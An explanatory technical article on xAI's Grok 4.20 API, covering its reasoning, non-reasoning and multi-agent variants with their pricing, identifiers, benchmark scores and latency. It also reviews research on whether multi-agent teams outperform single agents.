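# The Grok 4.20 API: Its Reasoning, Non-Reasoning and Multi-Agent Models, Their Price and Their Reception

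## What xAI released in March 2026

Grok 4.20 is a large language model from xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk founded in 2023 and that now operates as SpaceXSI. In March 2026 xAI released the model to software developers in three variants: one that reasons before it answers, one that answers directly, and one that has several agents work on a request and returns one answer. All three cost $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, and had a context window of 2 million tokens. The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin*, a news report on the release, called that price competitive among Western models. xAI has since lowered the price, and its documentation now lists a smaller context window.

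### What the terms mean

An API, or application programming interface, lets a developer's program send requests to a model and use the replies without going through a chat app. For example, a shop's website might send in a customer's complaint and show the model's draft answer to a member of staff. xAI bills the developer for each request.

xAI bills by the token, the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often a short word or part of a longer one, so "cat" would normally be one token and "uncooperative" several. In *Grok 4.20 0309 v2*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares AI models, equates 2 million tokens with about 3,000 A4 pages of 12-point type. At that rate, a 15-page contract is roughly 10,000 tokens.

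Input and output have separate prices. Input is everything the developer sends, including instructions, documents and the earlier turns of a conversation. Output is what the model produces. Developers usually write the two prices as a pair, so $2/$6 means $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. At those prices, if a program sends the 15-page contract and gets back a 1,000-token summary, the input costs 2 cents and the output 0.6 cents, for a total of 2.6 cents.

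Reasoning tokens, which a reasoning model produces while working towards an answer, raise that figure. xAI bills them as output even when the developer never sees them. If the model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens on the contract before it writes the same summary, xAI bills for 4,000 output tokens instead of 1,000, and the request costs 4.4 cents. A non-reasoning model starts on the answer without producing these tokens.

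The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one request. A window of 256,000 tokens holds fewer than 400 of those A4 pages, so a developer has to cut or split anything longer. A window of 2 million tokens may hold a long set of legal files whole.

The Intelligence Index is Artificial Analysis's composite score for comparing models, calculated from a set of benchmarks. The Decoder reported that in March 2026 Grok 4.20 scored 48 with reasoning switched on, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 both scored 57. Artificial Analysis changes the set of benchmarks from time to time, so scores from different versions of the index are not comparable.

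### The Grok models before it

xAI already had two quite different kinds of model on sale through its API. The expensive one was Grok 4, from July 2025. The cheap ones were the "Fast" models, of which Grok 4.1 Fast, from November 2025, was the latest. The dates and prices below come from Sim's *xAI models*, a directory that belongs to a tool for building AI workflows. The last column prices the contract summary from above, without any reasoning tokens.

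| Model | Release | Price | Context window (tokens) | Contract summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | $3/$15 | 256,000 | 4.5 cents |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | $0.20/$0.50 | 2 million | 0.25 cents |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19 November 2025 | $0.20/$0.50 | 2 million | 0.25 cents |
| Grok 4.20 | March 2026 | $2/$6 | 2 million | 2.6 cents |

Grok 4.20 was cheaper than Grok 4 but much more expensive than Grok 4.1 Fast. Compared with Grok 4, its input price was a third lower and its output price 60 per cent lower, its context window was almost eight times as large, and it scored six points higher on the Intelligence Index. Compared with Grok 4.1 Fast, it cost ten times as much for input and twelve times as much for output, with a context window of the same size.

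xAI had offered a 2-million-token window since September 2025, and it had already sold its Fast models in reasoning and non-reasoning versions. In March 2026 it put the large window on what it called its flagship, at a lower price than the old flagship's. The multi-agent model was new to the API, as none of the nine earlier xAI models in Sim's directory is of that kind. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models, gives 1 September 2025 as the cutoff date for Grok 4.20's knowledge, while Grok 4's was November 2024.

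xAI first released Grok 4.20 on 17 February 2026, as a beta for users of its consumer chatbot. It released the API to developers about three weeks later.

### When the API opened

xAI's own record gives the month and no day. SpaceXSI's *Release Notes*, the running list of changes to the API, has a line under March: "Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.20 Multi-agent are live". The notes put the newest items first, and this is the last of the four entries for March, which fits a date early in the month. It doesn't get any closer than that.

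The number 0309 in the models' full names stands for 9 March, the date of the build (the particular version of the model that xAI put on its servers). The release date may differ from the build date, though the two matched for Grok 4, which xAI unveiled on 9 July 2025 and labelled 0709.

Outside trackers mostly agree on 9 March. *Grok 4.20 Reasoning*, from the cloud company Vercel, which resells access to the model, gives that date, as does LLM Stats' *Grok-4.20 Multi-Agent Beta*. Both are weak as independent evidence, since the date could have been copied from the label. Sim gives 10 March for all three variants. That date can't come from the label, but it may only be the day someone there noticed them.

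The best estimate for the day the API opened is 9 or 10 March, and it was open by 12 March at the latest. OpenRouter listed the beta on 12 March, according to its *xAI: Grok 4.20 Beta* (2026). Vals AI's *Grok 4.20 (Reasoning)* (2026) records that by 13 March the testing company had run the reasoning model through its full set of benchmarks using xAI's API, which required working access. It also notes that the model was "still in beta".

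OpenRouter listed the models without the word "beta" on 31 March, which some sources misleadingly give as the release date. OpenRouter's *xAI: Grok 4.20* (2026) and its listing for the multi-agent model both carry that date. Nothing suggests a second launch. The web address of the newer listing still contains the date 20260309, and xAI's documentation treats the beta and non-beta names as names for one build. OpenRouter's entry for the multi-agent model on 31 March also showed an unchanged price of $2/$6.

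Much of the confusion comes from how little xAI published. The line in the release notes links only to the documentation for the multi-agent model, and it omits the price, the context window and the non-reasoning variant. SpaceXSI links to full announcements for Grok 4.1 Fast, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, but there seems to have been none for Grok 4.20. xAI did add a notice to its sales page for business customers, *The Next Frontier of Enterprise AI*, under the heading "Grok 4.20: Available via API", with a sentence praising the model's speed and low rate of hallucination (confident false answers). But the newest item in the page's list of company news was still the SpaceX deal of February. Aigazine, a minor news site and a weak source, reported that a user named XFreeze first spotted the new models on xAI's pricing page, which fits the apparent lack of an announcement.

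### Identifiers, snapshots and aliases

A program chooses a model by putting the model's identifier, an exact string of text, in the request. Each Grok 4.20 variant has had two main identifiers, one from the launch and one from after xAI dropped "beta".

| Variant | At launch | After "beta" was gone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | `grok-4.20-beta-0309-reasoning` | `grok-4.20-0309-reasoning` |
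| Non-reasoning | `grok-4.20-beta-0309-non-reasoning` | `grok-4.20-0309-non-reasoning` |
| Multi-agent | `grok-4.20-multi-agent-beta-0309` | `grok-4.20-multi-agent-0309` |

All six names contain a date, so each refers to a snapshot, a single build of the model that xAI is supposed to leave unchanged. Developers like snapshots because a program that worked in testing should keep working. An alias is another name that xAI can point at any build it chooses. Under xAI's general rule, the bare model name points to the latest stable version, a name ending in `-latest` points to the newest version of any kind, and a name with a date points only to that build. A developer who uses an alias gets improvements without changing the program, but an update may also break it.

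xAI's *Grok 4.20*, the documentation page for the reasoning model, lists the shortest name, `grok-4.20`, as an alias for that model. Developers who use this name therefore pay for reasoning tokens, and those who want direct answers have to request the non-reasoning model by name. The same page also lists the reasoning model's launch identifier as an alias, so programs from early March kept working after xAI dropped "beta" from the name. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent Beta* likewise lists the multi-agent model's launch identifier as an alias. xAI dropped "beta" from that model's identifier too, but kept it in the page's heading.

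Both pages also list names containing "experimental-beta-0304", evidently for a test build from 4 March, five days before the one xAI released. It is unclear whether anyone outside the company could use that test build. Its names now lead to the 9 March build, so a developer who uses them gets the later build.

The 0309 model itself may have changed after its release. Artificial Analysis has a separate entry for "Grok 4.20 0309 v2", with a release date of 7 April 2026. xAI probably altered the model in April and kept the March label. The April release notes don't mention such a change, so they wouldn't have alerted developers who relied on the date in the name.

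### The company's names

Sites now list the same model under three company names, depending on when they last updated their pages. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on 2 February 2026 (Berg, 2026, *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger*). When the Grok 4.20 API opened five weeks later, xAI was part of SpaceX but still used its old name.

Musk revealed the name SpaceXAI in May, and xAI officially adopted it on 6 July, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October, Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, after President Trump had called for a shift to the term "Super Intelligence" (Chu, 2026, *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The company's website carried the new name by mid-October, but Artificial Analysis and Vals AI still list Grok 4.20 under SpaceXAI.

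The documentation has changed accordingly, including in older entries. A release-notes item from December 2024 now has the heading "Replit & SpaceXSI", although SpaceXSI did not exist until almost two years later. The API itself has kept the older name. When SpaceXSI added Grok 4.7 to the release notes in September 2026, the entry described the model as available "on the xAI API".

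## The reasoning and non-reasoning models

The reasoning and non-reasoning models take the same kinds of input and cost the same per token. The reasoning model uses more tokens and takes several seconds longer to respond, but it gives better answers, on some tests by a wide margin.

### One request, step by step

A program calls either model by sending xAI the model's name, some instructions and a message, which may include an image. The two models differ only in that the reasoning model also generates reasoning tokens, which xAI charges for.

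Google Cloud's guide for developers, *Reasoning for Grok Models*, gives the token counts for a request that asked the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast "Who are you?" Google describes the same token fields for Grok reasoning models in general. The input was 663 tokens, presumably because the service puts standing instructions ahead of the user's message. The model then used 124 tokens on reasoning and 50 on the answer, for a total of 837. At Grok 4.20's launch price, the 174 reasoning and answer tokens would cost about 0.10 cents, compared with 0.03 cents for the answer alone.

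In the same example, the `completion_tokens` field counts only the 50 tokens of the answer, and a separate field, `reasoning_tokens`, counts the reasoning. A developer who estimated a bill from `completion_tokens` alone would miss 71 per cent of the output.

The developer can see how many reasoning tokens the model used but can't read them. According to xAI's guide to these models, *Reasoning*, xAI encrypts the reasoning text and can return it encrypted on request. The developer can then send it back with the next message so that the model can build on its earlier work. Cloudflare, which also resells the model, describes it in *Grok 4.20 Reasoning* as "returning a reasoning trace alongside the final answer". That conflicts with Google's guide, in which all the response text appears in the ordinary answer field. xAI offers readable summaries of the reasoning for Grok 4.7, but its guide doesn't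 mention any for Grok 4.20.

Since the price cut that followed the launch, both models cost $1.25/$2.50, according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 (Non-Reasoning)* and the matching page for the reasoning model. Their bills for the same input therefore differ only if one model writes more tokens than the other.

That difference may be smaller than the names suggest, because the non-reasoning model writes long answers. *Grok 4.20 Beta Explained* (2026), a blog post by the training company Build Fast with AI, cites an Artificial Analysis count of 30 million tokens written by the model over the whole Intelligence Index, compared with a median of 4 million for comparable models. That output would cost $180 at the launch price. With reasoning, the full run cost Artificial Analysis $484 for input and output together, according to another blog post, gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Is Here* (2026). If both figures are right,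 reasoning made the run at most 2.7 times as expensive. The non-reasoning model was probably working through the harder problems in its visible answers. Neither blog is a strong source, and Build Fast with AI wrongly said that the multi-agent API had yet to open.

### Choosing a model and its settings

Each request to xAI specifies a model, so a program can send easy work to the non-reasoning model and hard work to the reasoning model. Google Cloud also uses separate names for the two models, `grok-4.20-reasoning` and `grok-4.20-non-reasoning`. OpenRouter uses one name, `x-ai/grok-4.20`, with a setting that turns reasoning on or off.

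xAI lists the same main features for both models:

- Text and images as input, with text as output.
- Function calling, in which the model asks the developer's own program to run a function, such as looking up an order, and then uses the result.
- Structured outputs, which hold the reply to a format that the developer has set, such as a form with fixed fields.

xAI's page for the non-reasoning model also lists "Reasoning" as a capability. This is almost certainly left over from a page template, since Artificial Analysis describes the model as giving direct responses.

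Neither model seems to have a setting for how much to reason, so developers can only choose between reasoning and no reasoning. xAI lists such a setting, `reasoning_effort`, for Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, and Google's guide says the Grok reasoning models it covers don't support it. The multi-agent model accepts a similar setting, but it controls the number of agents. xAI dropped the split between reasoning and non-reasoning models with Grok 4.3, which has one name and four levels of effort, including "none", according to an earlier version of xAI's guide. From Grok 4.5 onwards, developers can lower the effort but can't turn reasoning off.

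xAI returns an error if a request to a reasoning model includes any of three other settings: `presencePenalty` and `frequencyPenalty`, which discourage repetition, and `stop`, which ends the output when a chosen piece of text appears. A program that uses any of them and works with the non-reasoning model may therefore fail if the developer changes only the model name. This could also happen if the developer shortens the name to `grok-4.20`, which is an alias for the reasoning model.

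### What reasoning adds to the scores

Artificial Analysis tested both models around the time of the launch, which SpaceXSI now dates to 10 March in its release notes. The test descriptions below are based on *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article about the Intelligence Index.

| Test | What it asks of the model | With reasoning | Without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
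| Intelligence Index | Composite of several tests | 48.5 | 29.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 88.5% | 78.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-level questions from many fields | 30.0% | 22.5% |
| SciCode | Write code for scientific problems | 44.7% | 32.2% |
| IFBench | Follow instructions | 82.9% | 47.8% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | Work with a user to solve a technical support problem | 96.5% | 69.6% |
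| Terminal-Bench Hard | Do coding and data tasks at a command line | 40.9% | 22.0% |

These scores are second-hand. Design for Online copied them from Artificial Analysis for *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)* (2026) and its companion page on the non-reasoning model. LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 0309 (Reasoning)* has identical figures, but they also come from Artificial Analysis, so the match only rules out a copying mistake. A post by Artificial Analysis (2026) of 30 April, on the launch of Grok 4.3, provides a partial first-hand check. It lists the April revision of Grok 4.20, with reasoning, at 81 per cent on IFBench and 93 per cent on τ²-Bench, both within four points of the March scores in the table.

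Reasoning made the most difference on IFBench, at 35 points. xAI advertises "strict prompt adherence" for both models in identical words, but a model that scores under 50 per cent on following instructions hardly deserves the phrase. On τ²-Bench, the failure rate fell from about 30 per cent to under 4 per cent. The ten-point gain on GPQA Diamond looks modest by comparison, perhaps because those questions depend more on what a model already knows. Even there, reasoning removed almost half of the wrong answers. (The gap on long documents was wider than any of these.)

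The non-reasoning model also looks weak beside xAI's cheaper Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored about 39 on the Intelligence Index, based on the nine-point gap that gu-log reports. That score was presumably with reasoning on. On this measure, a developer who could wait for an answer would have done better with Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning than with Grok 4.20 without it.

Small differences in these scores mean little. LLMBase's *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Non-reasoning)* puts the April revision about ten points below the March model on τ²-Bench, at 59.9 per cent, and five points below it on Terminal-Bench Hard, but the Intelligence Index score fell only from 29.7 to 29.0. The revision may have made the model worse at multi-step tasks, or the results may vary that much between runs. The gaps of 19 to 35 points between the reasoning and non-reasoning models are too large for either explanation.

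### The wait for an answer

Two measurements matter for speed. The time to the first answer token is how long the user waits for the answer to begin. Output speed is the number of tokens the model writes per second after that. All the figures below come from Artificial Analysis.

| Date | First answer token, with reasoning | First answer token, without | Tokens per second, with reasoning | Tokens per second, without |
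| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-March 2026 | – | 0.54 s | 267 | 232.5 |
| Late April 2026 | – | – | 139.0 | 123.2 |
| 22 November 2026 | 9.23 s | 1.21 s | 132 | 133 |
| 1 December 2026 | 7.41 s | 1.13 s | 144 | 127 |

The March figures come via gu-log and Build Fast with AI, and the April ones via Design for Online. The later rows are for the April revision and come directly from Artificial Analysis. The speed column in its table is unlabeled, but the unit is probably tokens per second.

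The two models generate text at about the same speed, so nearly all of the difference in response time comes from the wait before the answer. In the November measurement, the reasoning model took eight seconds longer to begin answering. At 132 tokens per second, it could generate roughly 1,000 reasoning tokens in that time, which would cost 0.6 cents at the launch price.

Grok 4.20's output speed fell by almost half between March and late April. Artificial Analysis gives no reason for the drop, but a new model may run faster while few people are using it.

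The wait also depends heavily on the task. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.20 0309 v2 (Reasoning)* listed the reasoning model's time to first token as 19.56 seconds. Vals AI recorded an average of 2 minutes 24 seconds for the reasoning model across its tests in March. An agent that calls several functions in a row may reason again after each result, so the delays add up. Streaming shows the answer piece by piece as the model writes it, which makes a slow answer feel faster, but it can't help before the first answer token exists.

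The best argument for the non-reasoning model is that it starts responding quickly. xAI recommended it on its sales page for "latency-sensitive use cases". In *SpaceXAI*, Artificial Analysis' comparison of the company's models, it still has the second-fastest start, behind the later Grok 4.3 with reasoning off, which takes 1.03 seconds, and ahead of the later Grok 4.5, which takes 6.20 seconds.

### Two jobs compared

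Suppose a company wants to sort support tickets by department, and its engineers want help diagnosing software faults. The token counts and the speed of 130 tokens per second are assumptions. The costs use the launch price of $2/$6.

| | One support ticket | One software fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input tokens (assumed) | 400 | 20,000 |
| Answer tokens (assumed) | 10 | 800 |
| Reasoning tokens (assumed) | 300 | 6,000 |
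| Cost without reasoning | 0.086 cents | 4.5 cents |
| Cost with reasoning | 0.266 cents | 8.1 cents |
| Extra wait for reasoning | 2 seconds | 46 seconds |

Reasoning triples the cost of labelling a ticket, because the answer is a single label and the reasoning is thirty times as long. It nearly doubles the cost of handling the fault, a smaller increase because the long input makes up much of the bill with or without reasoning.

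For 100,000 tickets, the company would still pay only $86 without reasoning and $266 with it. If each ticket sent to the wrong department wastes 50 cents of staff time, reasoning pays for itself once it prevents 360 mistakes, or about one in every 280 tickets. So price alone is a poor argument against reasoning, even for simple work. The non-reasoning model makes more sense if a customer is waiting for the reply, or if a trial on a few hundred real tickets shows that it sorts them just as well. It might, since structured outputs can limit the answer to a fixed list of departments, which makes the low IFBench score less important.

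For the fault, the extra 3.6 cents equals about two seconds of an engineer's time at $60 an hour. The 46-second wait costs more if the engineer sits and watches, but a wrong diagnosis would waste much more time. Terminal-Bench Hard is the test closest to this job, and reasoning nearly doubled the score on it. The reasoning model still failed about three tasks in five, so the engineer would have to check its diagnosis before acting on it.

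## How the multi-agent model works

Each agent in the multi-agent model is a language model working in a loop. It calls a tool such as web search, reads the result, and then either calls another tool or writes up what it has found. One agent, the leader agent, writes the answer that the developer receives. The developer also pays for the work of the other agents, called sub-agents, but can't read it.

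### From question to answer

One example in xAI's *Multi Agent*, the company's guide to the model, is a request to research recent breakthroughs in quantum computing and summarise them. It would run roughly like this:

1. The developer's program sends the question to xAI, names the model `grok-4.20-multi-agent`, and lists the built-in tools that the agents may use. In this example they are web search and X search, which looks through posts on X.
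2. xAI starts the agents, which take on different parts of the research, such as searching or analysing data.
3. The agents search at the same time. xAI's servers run each tool call and return the result to the agents.
4. The agents discuss what they have found, and may search again in the light of it.
5. The leader agent draws the discussion together and writes the answer.
6. xAI returns the answer and the leader agent's own tool calls, along with counts of the tokens and tool calls used.

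Steps 2 to 4 probably overlap. xAI describes them in a few sentences and doesn't say how the agents divide the work, how many rounds of discussion they have, or what the leader agent does if two agents disagree. It isn't clear whether the leader agent hands out tasks at the start or only writes up the discussion at the end.

The other built-in tools include code execution and a search of the developer's own document collections. The model also works without tools, but the agents then rely only on their training. That may be enough to compare programming languages, but it would work poorly for researching recent breakthroughs because the model's knowledge stops in September 2025.

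xAI advises developers to spell out what they want compared. Its example of a bad prompt is a general request to hear about electric vehicles. The better version asks for the top three manufacturers, compared by battery technology, range, charging infrastructure and projected sales. Any model would do better with the second prompt, but it may help this one more, because it gives the agents separate pieces to work on.

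### Four agents or sixteen

Developers can choose either 4 or 16 agents. In xAI's own programming library, they do this with the `agent_count` setting. Developers who use other libraries or send web requests directly must use the effort setting instead, which on this model controls the number of agents rather than the amount of reasoning.

| How the program connects | Setting | 4 agents | 16 agents |
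| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI's library | `agent_count` | 4 | 16 |
| OpenAI's library | `reasoning.effort` | low or medium | high or xhigh |
| Vercel's library | `reasoningEffort` | low or medium | high or xhigh |
| Direct web request | `reasoning.effort` | low or medium | high or xhigh |

Going from low to medium effort therefore has no documented effect, but going from medium to high quadruples the number of agents. A developer who has been using Grok 4.5 or a later model at high effort and changes only the model name might not expect this. xAI documents no setting for how much each agent reasons. Several of its examples omit the effort setting, but it doesn't document the default number of agents, so choosing one explicitly is safer.

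xAI recommends 4 agents for focused questions and 16 for complex research. Its example for 4 agents is a question about the differences between TCP and UDP, two basic internet protocols. This is textbook material, and a single model could presumably answer it for much less. The example for 16 agents asks for a comparison of Rust, Go and Haskell on memory safety, concurrency, productivity and the maturity of their ecosystems. xAI warns that 16 agents use significantly more tokens and take longer, but the guide has no test results to show how much better the answers are.

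The agents seem to run in parallel. In December 2026 OpenRouter listed the multi-agent model's output speed as about 450 to 460 tokens per second, more than three times the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for the reasoning model. Several agents writing at once would explain the difference if OpenRouter counts the sub-agents' tokens as well as the leader agent's. The higher speed doesn't necessarily mean that the answer arrives sooner, because the developer may never see most of those tokens.

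### The sub-agents' encrypted work

By default, xAI doesn't return the sub-agents' reasoning, tool calls or writing. Developers who use xAI's library can set `use_encrypted_content` to true to receive all of it in encrypted form. They can't read it, but they can send it back with a follow-up question, as they can with the reasoning model's encrypted reasoning.

Suppose a developer asks about the leading methods of carbon capture, and then asks which costs least per ton. While researching the first question, a sub-agent may have read cost figures that the leader agent left out of its answer. The encrypted data lets the agents use those figures for the second question, when they might otherwise have to search again.

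A program can also continue a conversation more simply by sending the last response's identifier in a field called `previous_response_id`. The agents then use the earlier exchange as context. xAI doesn't specify whether that context includes the sub-agents' work or just the conversation the developer can see.

The encryption also prevents a developer from seeing how the agents disagreed. If three agents found one figure for a company's revenue and a fourth found another, the answer might mention the conflict or might give only one figure. The developer could ask for a list of disagreements, but it would be the leader agent's summary, with no record to check it against. The developer can still open any sources the answer cites and check those.

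Access to the agents' logs can matter a lot when judging whether a team is worth its cost. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) built a team from a small open model, with a planner, an executor that chose the actions, and a critic. The team completed 76.9 per cent of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, against 75.4 per cent for a single agent, a difference well within chance. It also made 1.8 times as many calls to the model. The researchers could see from the full logs why the team helped so little: the planner had run 537 times and the critic 163 times without changing the executor's decision. A developer using Grok can't run that check, so can't tell whether the sub-agents improved an answer or only added to the bill.

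### What the model can't do

xAI still labels the multi-agent model a beta, and warns that the interface may change in ways that break existing programs. There are three further limits, two of which are easy to work around.

The multi-agent model doesn't work with the Chat Completions API, the older of the two OpenAI request formats that xAI supports. Developers have to use the newer Responses API or xAI's library. Many existing programs use Chat Completions, and switching them to this model means rewriting the code that sends requests and reads replies, as well as changing the model name.

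It also rejects `max_tokens`, the usual Chat Completions setting for limiting reply length. The June 2026 version of xAI's *Multi Agent* listed the setting as unsupported and offered no alternative. The current version, updated on 24 November, tells developers to use `max_output_tokens`, the equivalent setting in the Responses API. xAI doesn't make clear whether the cap covers the sub-agents' tokens or only the leader agent's, so relying on it to limit spending would be risky.

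The third limit is more serious. According to the guide, the model can't use client-side functions, which run in the developer's own program. For example, it can search the web for a product's reviews but can't call a function in a shop's program to check how many are in stock. It does accept remote tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside services. A shop could therefore put its stock lookup on an MCP server that xAI can reach over the internet, but this takes more work and exposes an internal system to outside requests.

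xAI's documentation contradicts itself on this point. The current model page from xAI lists function calling among the multi-agent model's capabilities, as it did in July. The companies that resell the model disagree too. Oracle's *xAI Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent*, the documentation for Oracle's cloud customers, has "Function Calling: Yes, through the API", while OpenRouter lists function calling as unavailable.

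The guide is more likely to be right, because it addresses this restriction specifically and the restriction remained after at least one revision. The model page has only a generic line about connecting the model to "external tools and systems". That line could be left over from a template, like the "Reasoning" label on the non-reasoning model's page, or it could refer loosely to the built-in and MCP tools. Oracle may have copied xAI's model page. A developer who needs function calling should send a test request before building on the multi-agent model.

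### The consumer version and its named agents

Many descriptions of Grok 4.20 give its agents names, which come from the consumer chatbot that xAI launched in February. APIYI, a reseller of access to AI models, lists four:

- Grok, the captain, coordinates the others.
- Harper does research and checks facts.
- Benjamin handles logic, mathematics and code.
- Lucas works on creative synthesis and plays devil's advocate.

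xAI's guide to the API doesn't mention these names. It describes only in general terms how the agents specialise, and developers have no setting for assigning roles. The 4-agent setting may still use the four characters, but they can't by themselves account for 16 agents, and xAI hasn't described how roles are divided among that many.

The names have also caused some confusion about which models have agents. APIYI presents the four-agent system as the core innovation of Grok 4.20 as a whole, but xAI lists `grok-4.20-multi-agent` as the only model in the API that supports it. Developers who call the reasoning model therefore can't rely on the Harper agent to check facts.

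### The claim that cross-checking cut hallucinations

The best-known figure for the agents is a 65 per cent fall in hallucinations, from about 12 per cent to 4.2 per cent. The figure is real, but it almost certainly comes from a test of an earlier model that had no team of agents. Verdent, which sells an AI coding tool, presents it as xAI's own comparison of Grok 4.20 with "single-model baselines", in a passage on how agents catch errors by disagreeing.

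xAI published that test on 17 November 2025, in its announcement of Grok 4.1, three months before the four agents appeared. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) compares that model with Grok 4 Fast. Both were single, non-reasoning models with web search. The rate fell from 12.09 to 4.22 per cent, according to VentureBeat, which works out at 65 per cent. TechRepublic's *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users* has the same two figures and likewise attributes them to the non-reasoning model. xAI put the improvement down to changes in how it trained the model.

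xAI published a short description of its method. It took a sample of real questions from users looking for information and broke each answer into individual factual claims. It then calculated the percentage of claims in each answer that had a major or minor error, and averaged those percentages over all the answers. An answer with 20 claims and one error would count as 5 per cent. xAI didn't publish the questions, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. It also ran a public benchmark of 500 biography questions, on which VentureBeat reported that the error rate fell from 9.89 to 2.97 per cent.

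By 20 February 2026, three days after the consumer launch, the figure was being credited to the agents. Intelligibberish's *xAI's Grok 4.20 Uses Four AI Agents That Argue With Each Other* (2026), a post on a minor site, describes a 65 per cent reduction "compared to Grok 4.1" and attributes it to the agents checking one another's work. This reverses the comparison, in which Grok 4.1 was the model with the lower rate. A further 65 per cent cut would have brought the rate down to about 1.5 per cent, which xAI doesn't appear to have claimed anywhere.

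According to the same post, xAI had published no technical article or paper on the design. No method seems to have been published since for the claim that cross-checking reduced hallucinations, most likely because no one tested it. Cross-checking might still reduce them, but to find out, xAI would have to give the same questions to one agent and to several, and count the errors.

### Whether several agents beat one

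Researchers have run comparisons of this kind with other models. The main difficulty is making them fair. A team of 16 agents that uses 16 times as many tokens as a single agent should do better, but the single agent might have done just as well with the same number of tokens.

In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and multi-agent teams the same limit on reasoning tokens. The single agent could use all the tokens itself, while the teams had to divide them among their agents. They tested four models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families on questions from two benchmarks that take several steps to answer.

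Two of their five team designs resemble how people describe Grok. In the "parallel roles" design, two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic work on the question separately, and an aggregator combines the results. In the "debate" design, two agents answer separately and criticise each other's answers before an aggregator decides. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the models and benchmarks.

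| Limit on reasoning tokens | Single agent | Parallel roles | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 36.5 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 41.7 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 42.3 | 42.0 |

The teams were clearly more accurate than the single agent only at a limit of 100 tokens, which Tran and Kiela consider too few for any useful reasoning. At 1,000 tokens the single agent led by three to four points, and at 10,000 the gap was less than a point. The single agent also tended to stop well short of its limit, so it did as well or better with fewer tokens.

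Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model in the study, produced one of the better results for the teams. With a limit of 5,000 tokens on the harder benchmark, debate scored 47.0 per cent and the single agent 41.9. But the single agent reached 45.5 when Tran and Kiela told it to work through possible interpretations of the question before answering, so a longer prompt gave most of the apparent benefit of debate.

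They explain the general pattern with a result from information theory. Let *C* be everything the single agent has in front of it, *Y* the correct answer, and *M* the messages that team members write from *C*. The data processing inequality states that

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message can lose information about the answer, but it can't contain more than the material it was based on. An agent that reads only the messages therefore can't, in principle, do better than one that makes perfect use of all the material.

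This argument might not apply to Grok, for two reasons. First, real models don't make perfect use of what they read. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70 per cent of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team of agents working in sequence overtook the single agent. However, when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, which is closer to a page of search results, the single agent stayed ahead. Second, the argument assumes that the single agent already has all the material. Grok's sub-agents can each find different pages, and Tran and Kiela didn't test teams with tools.

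*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. It gave teams and single agents the same total number of working steps, which is a looser match than giving them equal tokens. Its "centralized" design, in which an orchestrator directs the other agents and combines their work, is probably the closest to a leader agent with sub-agents.

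| Task | Single agent | Centralized team |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% |
| Finding information across websites | 31.8% | about the same |
| Business tasks with many tools | 62.9% | slightly lower |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% |

The results depended heavily on the task. A financial question splits up well because one agent can look for news about a merger while another reads the company's filings. But crafting an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that have to happen in order. In that task, the team wasted its allowance on messages by having one agent look up a recipe and another check the inventory, although any agent could see both at once.

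The first two rows are relevant to Grok because xAI sells the multi-agent model for research. They suggest that the model could help greatly with a question that has several separate parts, but not at all with a search for a single fact. On the web task, agents that worked alone and then pooled their results did 35 per cent worse than a single agent, so the leader agent and the discussion between agents may be important.

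Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule of thumb: extra agents tend to help if a single agent gets less than about 45 per cent of a task right, and to hurt above that. The rule did badly in a later test on customer service. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of three: an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that used the database, and an adviser on company policy. The team shared a limit on output and reasoning tokens, based on how many the single agent had used. Over about 7,950 simulated conversations, the team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 44 points). It did worse even in the two cases where the rule predicted it would do better.

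This is the strongest result against teams, partly because Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance. They acknowledge a flaw in the experiment. The orchestrator had to plan without seeing the descriptions of the database tools, and when the database agent was told to change records, it followed the instruction exactly only about a quarter of the time. A better-built team would probably have lost by less. Without the token limit, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times the tokens. Grok's multi-agent model is a poor candidate for this kind of work anyway, because it can't call functions in the developer's program.

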